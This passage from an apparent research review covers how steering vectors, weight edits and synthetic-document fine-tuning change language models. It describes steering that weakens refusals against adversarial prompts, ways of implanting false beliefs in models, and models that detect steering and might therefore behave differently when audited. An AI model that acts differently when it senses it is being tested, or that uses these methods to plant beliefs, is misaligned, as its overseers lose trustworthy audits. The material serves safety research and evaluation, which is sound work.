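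Xiong, He and colleagues found in *Steering Externalities* (2026) that vectors with harmless labels can also weaken refusals. Measuring a vector's overlap with the refusal direction might identify such vectors in advance, but the evidence conflicts. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In all but the smallest, vectors pointing away from the refusal direction made the model more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. Ong and colleagues, however, found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal.

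Both results could be correct. Li and colleagues based their correlations on the kind of adversarial prompts that gave the clearest effect, while Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests. Overlap might predict what happens under pressure but not otherwise. Even in Li and colleagues' study, overlap was only part of the cause, because removing it from the vectors usually reduced their effect on safety by just 15% to 25%. A large overlap is a good reason to reject a vector, but a vector with little overlap may still be unsafe.

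### Larger models and adversarial training examples

Goyal and Daumé tested small models and steered one property at a time, but there is little sign that the problem disappears with size. Averaged over two kinds of adversarial prompt, the vectors that Li and colleagues tested changed the attack success rate by about 2 percentage points on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 11 on the 7-billion, 18 on the 14-billion and 15 on the 32-billion. These averages count increases and decreases alike. Frontier models are far larger and have more safety training, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for them. Operators who combine several vectors have even less evidence to rely on, since the side effects may add up or cancel.

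The 2,500 adversarial inputs came from only 25 prompts, which nobody had adapted to the steered models. A drop in safety on these inputs is enough to show that safety isn't robust, but the absence of a drop would have been weak evidence that it is.

The vectors may have failed because their designers didn't use adversarial prompts. Goyal and Daumé accept that including such prompts when tuning a vector or its strength might help, but doubt that the benefit would extend to new attacks. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) provide some evidence that it can. They corrected steering vectors using three kinds of adversarial prompt, and their test also included three other kinds. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, steering had raised the average attack success rate from 9.0% to 26.8%, and the correction lowered it to 7.5%. The protection extended to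 the kinds of prompt not used in the correction, and the vectors kept most of their intended effect.

The result may not hold for overrefusal, because Li and Kasneci steered traits such as power-seeking and corrigibility. Vectors for those traits can still work after losing their effect on refusal, but a vector against overrefusal has to change refusal to work. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the correction also raised refusals of harmless borderline requests by up to about four percentage points compared with the original vectors. That is a minor drawback when the aim is to change some other trait, but it would undo part of the benefit of an overrefusal vector. Someone who tunes such a vector on adversarial prompts should therefore test it on several kinds of prompt left out of the tuning, and measure the remaining overrefusal in the same run.

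## Testing whether knowledge has changed or only its expression

Researchers intervene on what a model knows as well as on behaviours such as refusal and flattery. They may want to correct an outdated fact, remove dangerous information, or make a model believe something false during a test. Surface control of a fact means the model gives the new answer to a familiar question but still uses the old fact everywhere else. Steering a model against a fact while it runs leaves the fact in its weights, so methods for changing knowledge usually rewrite the weights. A tester then has to check whether the model uses the new fact in tasks that don't mention it, keeps to it when challenged, and fails to recover the old one after a little retraining.

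### How an editor rewrites a single fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), in 2022. It first uses a procedure called causal tracing to locate the layers that matter for a fact. For example, the experimenter runs the model on the prompt "The usual oven temperature for a cake is" once normally and once with noise added to the vectors for "cake", so that the model no longer answers 350°F. The experimenter then repeats the noisy run many times, copying in a different activation from the normal run each time, and records how far this restores the probability of the right answer. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, copying in activations from middle-layer MLPs had a large effect at the last token of the subject.

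The next step is to change one of those MLPs. An MLP computes a vector k from its input and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce its output, v = Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table, in which k is the key for a subject and v is the information stored about it. The editor computes the key k* for "cake" and searches for a value v* that makes the model answer 450°F when v* replaces the MLP's output. The new matrix has to return v* for k* and change as little as possible for other keys:

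W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. W′k* equals v* exactly, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps the change small along directions where ordinary keys have large components.

Later in 2022, the same group's MEMIT extended the calculation to thousands of facts at once and spread the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2024, protects other knowledge more strongly. It collects keys k₀ from a large reference text and computes a matrix P that removes the directions they occupy, so that Pk₀ = 0. An edit of the form ΔP then leaves the output for those keys unchanged:

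(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀

The protection is only approximate, because keys from a large text occupy nearly every direction at least slightly and AlphaEdit ignores the weakest ones.

A small invented example shows why protecting other stored values requires a larger change to the weights. Suppose keys have two numbers and the stored value is an oven temperature, with W = (400, −50). The goal is to raise the value for cake from 350 to 450. The smallest change that does this is (50, 50). If the value for bread must also stay the same, the change becomes (0, 100).

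| Input | Key | Before | Smallest edit | Edit that protects bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | (1, 1) | 350 | 450 | 450 |
| Bread | (1, 0) | 400 | 450 | 400 |
| Indirect question about wear on cake ovens | (1, 0.1) | 395 | 450 | 405 |

The smallest edit sets everything to 450. The protected edit leaves bread unchanged but hardly affects the indirect question, which a real change of knowledge should affect. In this example, the editor can't both protect bread and update the indirect question, because the two have almost the same key.

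### Consequences that fail to follow

CounterFact, the benchmark that Meng and colleagues published with ROME, checks whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and to a paraphrase, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same. ROME did well, but the prompts are all requests for a fact in much the same form, so good scores support only claim 1 and a little of claims 3 and 4.

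In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it, which they called the edit's ripple effects. One edit in their benchmark, RippleEdits, changes Harriet Tubman's birthplace to Barnstable. If the edit had changed the model's knowledge, the model would also say she was born in Massachusetts. The editing methods they tested often failed to make such changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt scored best.

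The same year, Peter Hase and colleagues questioned the locating step. They found almost no relation between how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit at that layer worked. Edits often succeeded at layers where tracing had found little. Tracing shows that information about the cake passes through a layer, but edits at many other layers can also work, because an edit only has to write a strong enough signal into the residual stream for later layers to read. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor has found where the model stores the fact.

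### Belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed a much broader set of tests to measure belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. If a belief is deep, the model uses it in related tasks (generality), maintains it under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and represents it internally in the same way as facts it already treats as true.

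They wrote 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility. Nine are egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five are subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Five misstate events from before the model's training data ends, and five concern later events. Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

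One egregious fact says that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The table shows how each kind of test applies to it.

| Test | Task in the cake example |
|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Describe heat-safety rules for a commercial bakery |
| Rough estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast ovens wear out |
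| Open question | Give the usual baking temperature |
| Self-scrutiny | Answer from first principles, after a warning that training had taught it something false |
| Critique | Find the error in a text that recommends 450°F |
| Debate | Answer a second model's objections over four turns |
| Internal similarity | Produce activations that a truth probe reads as true for 450°F and false for 350°F |

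The first method was prompting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, making them as convincing as it could, and Slocum and colleagues used the best one. The second was AlphaEdit. They split each description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each claim as the subject, old object and new object that the algorithm requires.

The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents, including textbooks, news articles and academic papers, that treated the fact as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring up the fact everywhere. For each fact, the documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly 80 dollars to generate.

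Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on generality. Models given a fact either way used it in practical tasks, unless it was egregious, and in estimates several steps removed from it. AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

False facts introduced by prompting were less robust than those introduced by training on documents. When the system prompt told a model that it had just learned something false, prompted models used the fact much less, while models trained on documents used it only slightly less. One such fact was that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights, which they actually rejected. In the published transcripts of this test, the prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit both gave the true result. The model trained on documents repeated the false one, including the invented margin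 of 52% to 48%.

Training on documents also had limits. The model used the inverse cube law it had learned to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text containing the law, it could identify the law as false. A tester who had set only physics problems would have concluded that the belief was deep.

### What the comparison can and cannot establish

The scores leave out ambiguous replies. If 30 replies out of 100 fit the false fact, 10 fit the true one and 60 fit either, the reported rate would be 30/40 = 75%, although only 30 of the 100 replies showed that the model had used the false fact. This matters most for practical tasks, where the judge model had instructions to choose "ambiguous" whenever it was in doubt. The scores for events after the training data have a similar problem. The original model declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events and the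 fine-tuned model about a fifth, so the two scores cover different sets of replies.

AlphaEdit was also being used for something it wasn't designed to do. It was built to link one subject to one object, and a story with many connected claims doesn't fit that form well. According to Slocum and colleagues, the model couldn't connect short claims into one account, but longer claims mixed the surrounding words into the key, so the edit attached the new object to the whole phrase. Giving the algorithm more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. The result is good evidence that this kind of editing can't implant a complicated belief. It is weaker evidence about a simple correction, such as a new head of state, though the earlier ripple tests found failures with simple facts too.

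The variety of the documents mattered as much as their number. Slocum and colleagues kept the number at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions were used to generate them. The least varied set consisted of paraphrases of a single description. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on the indirect tests. Direct questions therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned to repeat a claim from one that has connected it with the rest of what it knows.

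The fact's initial plausibility also mattered. On most of the tests, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts. Anyone planning to implant a fact can measure this probability before producing the documents.

### Belief or pretence

A model that had learned to play along with a false fact might pass many of these tests. Slocum and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They told an untrained model to pretend the fact was true, then put it in situations where acting on the fact would cause harm. For subtle falsehoods and false versions of past events, it used the fact much less than models trained on documents did. They also trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend. When they removed that prompt, the model stopped using the fact. Ordinary training on documents therefore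 changes a model in a way that training it to pretend does not.

A warning at the top of every document, stating that its purpose was to make language models believe something untrue, weakened the models' belief in the egregious facts but made little or no difference to their belief in the others. The models could recognise the warning when asked about it, but it apparently had little influence on what they learned.

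Longer reasoning didn't undo the beliefs either. The team trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six false facts and encouraged it to examine them critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one reply about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models changed position partway through their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question what they have learned, so a model trained to do so might behave differently. The most capable models they tested, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series (released in 2025), held the false facts at least as firmly as smaller models did.

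Evidence in the conversation had a much stronger effect than argument. When a search tool returned a page with the true account, the trained models largely gave up the false fact. But the untrained model accepted a false page from the same tool almost as readily, even though it had learned the truth in its original training. Dropping a fact after reading a page that contradicts it is therefore a poor sign of shallow belief. It is still a practical problem for anyone who wants an implanted fact to last in a model with web access.

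### Reading belief from activations

For the internal tests, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish true from false general-knowledge statements and applied it to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the new claim as true and the old one as false. Facts implanted by either prompting or synthetic documents usually passed, except for the most egregious ones.

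The prompted models passed this test but abandoned the fact when asked to scrutinise it, so a pass may not show that a model's knowledge has changed. A probe trained on general knowledge may detect whatever the model is currently treating as true, including claims it has just read in its prompt. Adding the scrutiny instruction lowered the probe's score more for prompted models than for trained ones. Testers should therefore also run the probe with instructions like this one added.

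They also used a stricter test, adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They then trained a new probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. If any single direction marked implanted falsehoods as false, this procedure had a good chance of finding it. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but among those implanted with documents, it missed all of the ones about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

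The probe's success at detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact. When the team decomposed the probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, some latents responded to false claims and hypothetical scenarios, as expected if the model doubted the fact, but others responded to what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe could partly have been recognising their style.

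### Damage to other knowledge

Synthetic documents can implant a fact too strongly. Models trained without two precautions, the web pages and a masked tag at the start of each document, brought up the fact in unrelated conversations. One model had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. The precautions reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

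The training may also blur the model's general distinction between truth and falsehood. In *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an 8-billion-parameter model gave true statements an average score of 0.90 and false ones 0.02 before this training. The scores were 0.83 and 0.04 after training on the cake fact, and 0.70 and 0.03 after training on the claim that mathematics varies from place to place. The gap remained wide but narrowed in both cases, and a tester who asked only about cakes would miss this change.

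### False facts supplied in a prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these with a single run. They put a fact between special tags in the prompt, followed it with a document that treated the fact as true, and trained the model to predict the document. After repeating this for thousands of facts, they put a new fact between the tags and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

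Their main measure, the belief rate, counts a reply only if it uses the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about facts left out of training, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

The rise from 0.09 overstates how much the model's acceptance of the facts changed. When the original model used a fact, it nearly always cited the prompt as the source, which counted as a failure. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the share of replies that used the fact roughly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.57, while the share that used it without citing the prompt quadrupled, from 0.08 to 0.32. Part of the improvement was therefore in how the model talked about the fact. The gap was wider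 on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which used the facts in about 90% of its replies but did so without citing the prompt in 20% of replies or fewer.

The belief was also weaker under pressure than with a separate training run for each fact, especially when the user insisted over several turns that the fact was wrong. To stop the model from citing the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded it for using the fact without naming the source. This raised the belief rate, on some tests to the level reached with separate training runs. They warn that the reinforcement learning also makes the rate harder to trust, since the model may just have learned not to mention the prompt.

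To get around this, they read the activations with a refined version of the logit lens and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. Many appeared for the original model when a false fact stood between the tags. For the trained model, there were about as few as when it recalled a true fact, both before and after the reinforcement learning. This count is better evidence than the belief rate alone, because the reward depended only on the text. But it only measures whether words for falsehood are present, and a model could perhaps go along with a fact without representing it as either false or true.

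The model kept most of its ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, one advantage over models trained separately on a single false fact, which had lost that ability. Sutradhar and Roger's first attempts to use the method in audits gave negative results, partly because small models already acted on facts given in an ordinary system prompt.

### Suppressed or deleted

After an intervention meant to remove knowledge, a model that no longer names a fact may have lost it or may only have learned to avoid saying it. In principle, the standard for deletion is a model trained from the start without the information. Training one just for comparison is usually too expensive, so researchers use a short period of retraining as a substitute.

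Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a version of this test in 2024. The tester splits the removed facts into two unrelated halves, retrains the model on one half and asks about the other. If the facts are independent, retraining can't teach the model the second half, so any recovery beyond guessing has to come from information still in the weights. The test doesn't work without that independence. For example, if a model has forgotten that every player on a list plays basketball, retraining it on half of the list also teaches it the answer for the rest.

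In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this test to find out whether a better understanding of how models recall facts leads to more lasting edits. Earlier research had described recall in two stages. First, some MLPs look up the subject and add its attributes to the residual stream, so that the activations for an athlete's name include the athlete's sport. Later components then extract the relevant attribute and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that methods like causal tracing, which measure only the effect on the output, mostly find the extraction stage. Editing the components there would block one way of expressing the fact, but the model could still use the fact in other ways.

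They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a set of 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned the models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes, changing only those MLPs, only the components picked by causal tracing, or the whole model. The chosen MLPs and the causal tracing components contained the same number of parameters.

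The standard prompt was a sentence for the model to complete. When Guo and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions instead, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully. Models edited there chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. They also had a smaller advantage on facts from CounterFact.

Retraining showed a similar difference. After the models had relearned half of the altered athletes, those edited at the locations identified by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the other half, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%. Probing gave a similar result. In the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing, probes could still detect the true sport for nearly all the athletes. The probe comparison is somewhat biased towards the lookup edits, because Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers using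 the same kind of probe. The multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have this problem.

If we read the recovery figures as accuracies, we have to compare them with guessing. With three sports, a model that knew nothing about the athletes would be right about a third of the time. A score of 63% is far above that, so much of the knowledge had survived. A score of 20% is below it, probably because the edited models were still giving the false sports they had learned. In that case, the knowledge may have been deleted, or the false answers may still have been hiding it. Retraining for longer, or on new athletes, might show which.

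The retraining evidence also comes from a single task. When Guo and colleagues altered every athlete in one sport, the facts weren't independent and the test was too easy. On CounterFact, retraining recovered hardly anything whichever part of the model they had edited, so the test couldn't rank the methods there. In the smaller athlete experiments, half of the altered set was eight people, so one athlete changed a model's score by 12.5 points.

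Even so, the results complicate Hase and colleagues' conclusion that locating a fact doesn't help to edit it. Edits to the components with the largest effect on the output were no more lasting than changes to the whole model, as Hase and colleagues would have expected. Edits to the stage that supplies the fact were more lasting, at least for facts about which sport an athlete plays. AlphaEdit's poor results on belief depth don't count against this, because Slocum and colleagues chose its layers by causal tracing. Neither team compared synthetic documents with edits to the lookup layers on the same facts. Slocum and colleagues also didn't test whether retraining brings back the facts that their documents had overwritten.

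## Testing whether the model recovers from the intervention

Retraining can restore knowledge that an edit removed, but a model may also recover without retraining, while the intervention is still active. Within the computation of a single token, later layers can compensate for a change in an earlier one. A model can also recover over a longer reply, because its own words become part of its input, and words that don't fit the user's question can lead it back to the subject. The multiple-choice tests in most steering studies score a single token, so they can't detect this second kind of recovery.

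### How later layers compensate

Researchers found this compensation when they removed parts of models to see what the parts did. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer than usual, making up for part of the loss. The late MLPs, which usually lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

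Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test on ordinary text and several model families. They removed single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, and measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution to that score. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

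Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a normalisation step that divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the final activation is (8, 6) and the answer's score is the first number divided by the vector's length, 8/10 = 0.8. Removing a head that contributed (2, 0) leaves (6, 6), which has a length of about 8.5, so the score falls to 0.71 instead of the 0.6 it would have reached with the old length. Normalisation has recovered more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

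An ablation that barely changes behaviour may therefore have hit an important component, and its effect may differ between prompts because the repair varies. The evidence for repair is less direct with steering vectors, which add something instead of removing it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test on two models and four word tasks, in which the experimenters added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at later and later layers. They found no evidence that adding the vector quickly produced a self-sustaining state. Its effect would probably also weaken if later layers cancelled part of it.

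### Restarts in the middle of a reply

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied recovery over whole replies. They gave five models 38 everyday requests, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability, and boosted an unrelated sparse autoencoder latent at every token of the reply. For each request, they excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answer. They also excluded latents with abstract labels, because it is harder to tell when these have pulled a reply off topic.

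For each latent, McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength so that first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored each attempt separately and counted a new attempt only when the reply explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". They call this kind of recovery endogenous steering resistance, and measure it mainly by the share of all replies that restart and end with a better attempt than the first.

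In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while a latent for body positions was boosted. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

| Condition (Llama 3.3 70B) | Replies that restart | Replies that restart and improve |
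|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with an instruction to return to the topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering, with 26 selected latents ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with 26 random latents ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted and improved in less than 1% of replies. Without steering, the models tested never restarted in 7,892 replies, so the steering must have caused the restarts. The restarts didn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Vectors built from the activations for random Wikipedia titles gave a rate of 3.6% on the large Llama, though with only 278 replies the true rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 6.5%.

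The instruction told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With it, restarts were about four times as common, but the share that improved the answer stayed near half. Training had a similar effect when McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on written examples of self-correction. The model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

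The 26 selected latents were those whose activity differed most between replies paired with the right question and replies paired with a wrong one. Ablating them cut restarts by a quarter, while ablating random latents of similar activity did not, so the selected latents play some part in restarting. Their exact role is less clear. About half were more active on off-topic text, and on a second set of prompts, ablating only these or only the others reduced restarts. That set was small, and successful restarts fell from about 12 in 239 replies to between 7 and 9, a difference that chance could easily produce.

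### Reading the text or sensing the vector

A model might restart its answer in response to abnormal activations or to the off-topic text it has just written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic replies and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases. No steering vector was present, so the model could only have been responding to the text. Restarting therefore doesn't require the model to detect the intervention internally.

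About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's, so the vector makes correction harder even after a restart has begun. McKenzie and colleagues also report that the unsteered model restarted more often than a matched steered one (2% to 3%). This part of the comparison is weak because the matched runs excluded prompts on which the steered model had corrected itself early, and the overall steered rate of 7.4% is close to the lower end of the unsteered range.

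Another control tested whether on-topic text alone keeps a steered reply on topic after a restart, since a model tends to continue in the same way once a few relevant sentences are in place. For 447 successful recoveries, the team scored three kinds of text, all written under steering. Continuations with nothing before them averaged 8.7. Continuations of an on-topic passage, taken from an unsteered reply and as long as the model's own corrected text, averaged 30.4. The model's own text after the restart averaged 54.5. The on-topic passage accounts for a little under half of the improvement, and something else about the recovery accounts for the rest.

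That remainder may not be evidence of active resistance, because an explicit statement that the previous paragraph was wrong could be a stronger cue than a neutral on-topic passage. Selection may also have raised the last score. A recovery entered the sample only if its second attempt was better than its first, but the continuations of borrowed passages were not selected for success. Restarting the same replies several times from the word "wait" and scoring every continuation would remove this selection effect.

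### What a rate of 3.8% means

The model rarely recovered from steering. Fewer than 4% of replies included a successful restart, and first attempts averaged 26 points, compared with about 91 without steering. Scores tended to be either high or very low, so some of the replies without a restart had never left the topic. If every first attempt scored either 0 or 91, about 29% would have stayed on topic, and the model would have recovered in roughly 5% of the others.

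The figure counts only announced restarts, so it can't be used as a general estimate of how often models recover. A reply that drifts back to the question without comment counts as no recovery. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but when a human rated a sample of the same replies, those the judge had rated 8 or more out of 10 averaged only 3.3. Some of them had never gone off topic. The rate of unannounced recovery is therefore unknown.

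The rate also depends on the vectors and their strengths. Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, where the text was off topic but the model could still write coherently. The latents were for concrete topics unrelated to the request. By contrast, a vector against sycophancy produces replies that are still about the user's question, so there may be no jarring word to prompt a restart. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test vectors for honesty, harmful content or test awareness.

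For such a vector, a tester can cut long replies into equal parts and score the behaviour in each part, with and without steering. An effect that shrinks towards the end suggests recovery, unless the unsteered score changes in the same way. Human raters should check a sample of the scores, because the second judge did badly. In some prompts, the tester should also tell the model to stay on track, since that instruction quadrupled the restarts here and an ordinary user could type it.

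### Whether steering will stop working in larger models

Only the largest of the five models restarted more than rarely. With just one such model, the experiment can't show whether size or training made the difference. The result is still one of the reasons for a forecast about the range of usable steering strengths in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post. A vector is usable only at strengths high enough to produce the desired behaviour and low enough to leave the model acceptably coherent. For example, the usable range might be 4 to 10 in a small model, but if a larger model shows the behaviour only from 12 and loses coherence above 9, no strength works.

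The post predicts that the window will narrow as models get better at recovering from weak steering, until it closes. It tests this by steering Gemma 3 models of several sizes towards a false answer when asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. The post also measures the models' loss on five simple Python questions under steering. Smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they answered "owl" and could still write code. The largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two further questions, about a capital city and a planet, showed the same trend on the three smaller models.

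This is a very small experiment. One failed coding question changes the damage score by 20 percentage points, and each vector came from a single pair of words at a single layer. The author suspects that false facts are unusually hard to steer towards, because larger models may recall a fact through many layers at once. The author also admits to limited skill at steering, and is more worried by the difference between model sizes than by the failures themselves.

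Other studies of model size disagree. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that the same method changed refusal less in larger models, and suggests that their additional computation weakens the vector's effect. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave significantly better results than the 32-billion one in 8 of 16 set-ups and worse results in 2, with the rest inconclusive. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite among the much smaller Pythia models. Between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 and the average effect more than tripled, with little change above 2.8 billion. Steering may become easier while models are still learning to represent a concept cleanly, and harder after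 that, but nobody has tested one family of models through both stages.

One reader replied that the post tested only the simplest form of steering, and that steering methods might improve as models do. Another recommended steering at more layers and reported that their own weight-based method showed no clear limit on Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters. The author answered that safety would then depend on finding a better method for each new generation of models, which is less comfortable than having one that lasts. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a vector could still change a frontier model's behaviour in late 2025. The forecast is therefore a good reason to measure the window again on every new model, but weak evidence that it will soon close.

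### Whether models can detect steering

Auditors who steer a model usually assume that the model can't tell. If it could, it might treat the steering as a sign that it was being tested. To examine this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought into their activations, then added the vector for a word and asked whether they detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the word and named the word correctly.

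At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one, so their false alarm rate is probably below 3%. In some failures, the model first denied any injection, then wrote the injected word, called that odd and changed its answer. Such a reply, like the restarts, may depend only on the model reading its own text. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested real detection. The tests predate Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for current models.

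A model's denial that it was steered is poor evidence that it has no information about the steering vector. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first turn of a conversation, removed the vector and then asked about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with steering and 0.2% without. After the model had read a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier activations, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" a few layers before the end, which the last layers suppressed. The document doesn't help every model, and it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

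Part of this suppression seems to come from training models to refuse. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that ablating the refusal direction in Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. It describes a circuit in which some early features respond to many different injected vectors and switch off later features that produce a default "no". Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar division of roles in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. One group of attention heads affected whether the models reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select its position. When asked which of ten tokens carried an injected vector, the models were right in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the team had kept only the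 concepts that were easiest to locate, and the models also reported an injection in 11% to 37% of runs without one.

Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to introspection. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), large open models can detect that something has happened but often can't identify what. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that they are only sensitive to irregularities. Even that would be a problem for an auditor, because a model could behave differently whenever its activations were unusual, without identifying the vector responsible.

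Detecting an intervention doesn't necessarily help a model recover from it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors. The best model's detection rate on new concepts rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, with no false alarms. However, a model trained this way missed almost all vectors pointing in very different directions from those used in training. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and each gave the wrong answer more often than before the training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced gibberish, while the trained ones wrote fluently and gave the answer the vector pushed them towards.

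## Testing whether the intervention works through the mechanism it names

A "toxicity" vector that only makes prose more formal can still make replies less toxic, because formal prose is usually less abusive. On ordinary requests, it may do as well as a vector that changes how the model represents toxicity. But if a user asks for a hostile essay in an academic style, the reply would be formal even without the vector, so the vector changes little and the hostility remains. Testing Claim 6, that an intervention works by changing the internal variable it names, therefore helps predict where the effect will last.

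### Information that the model may not use

Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may read information that later layers never use, perhaps because it is left over from earlier processing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two remedies from earlier research. One is to give each word a random label and train a second probe to predict these labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the original, the original may have succeeded by memorising words. The other, from Yanai Elazar and colleagues, is to remove the direction the probe found and measure how the model's performance changes.

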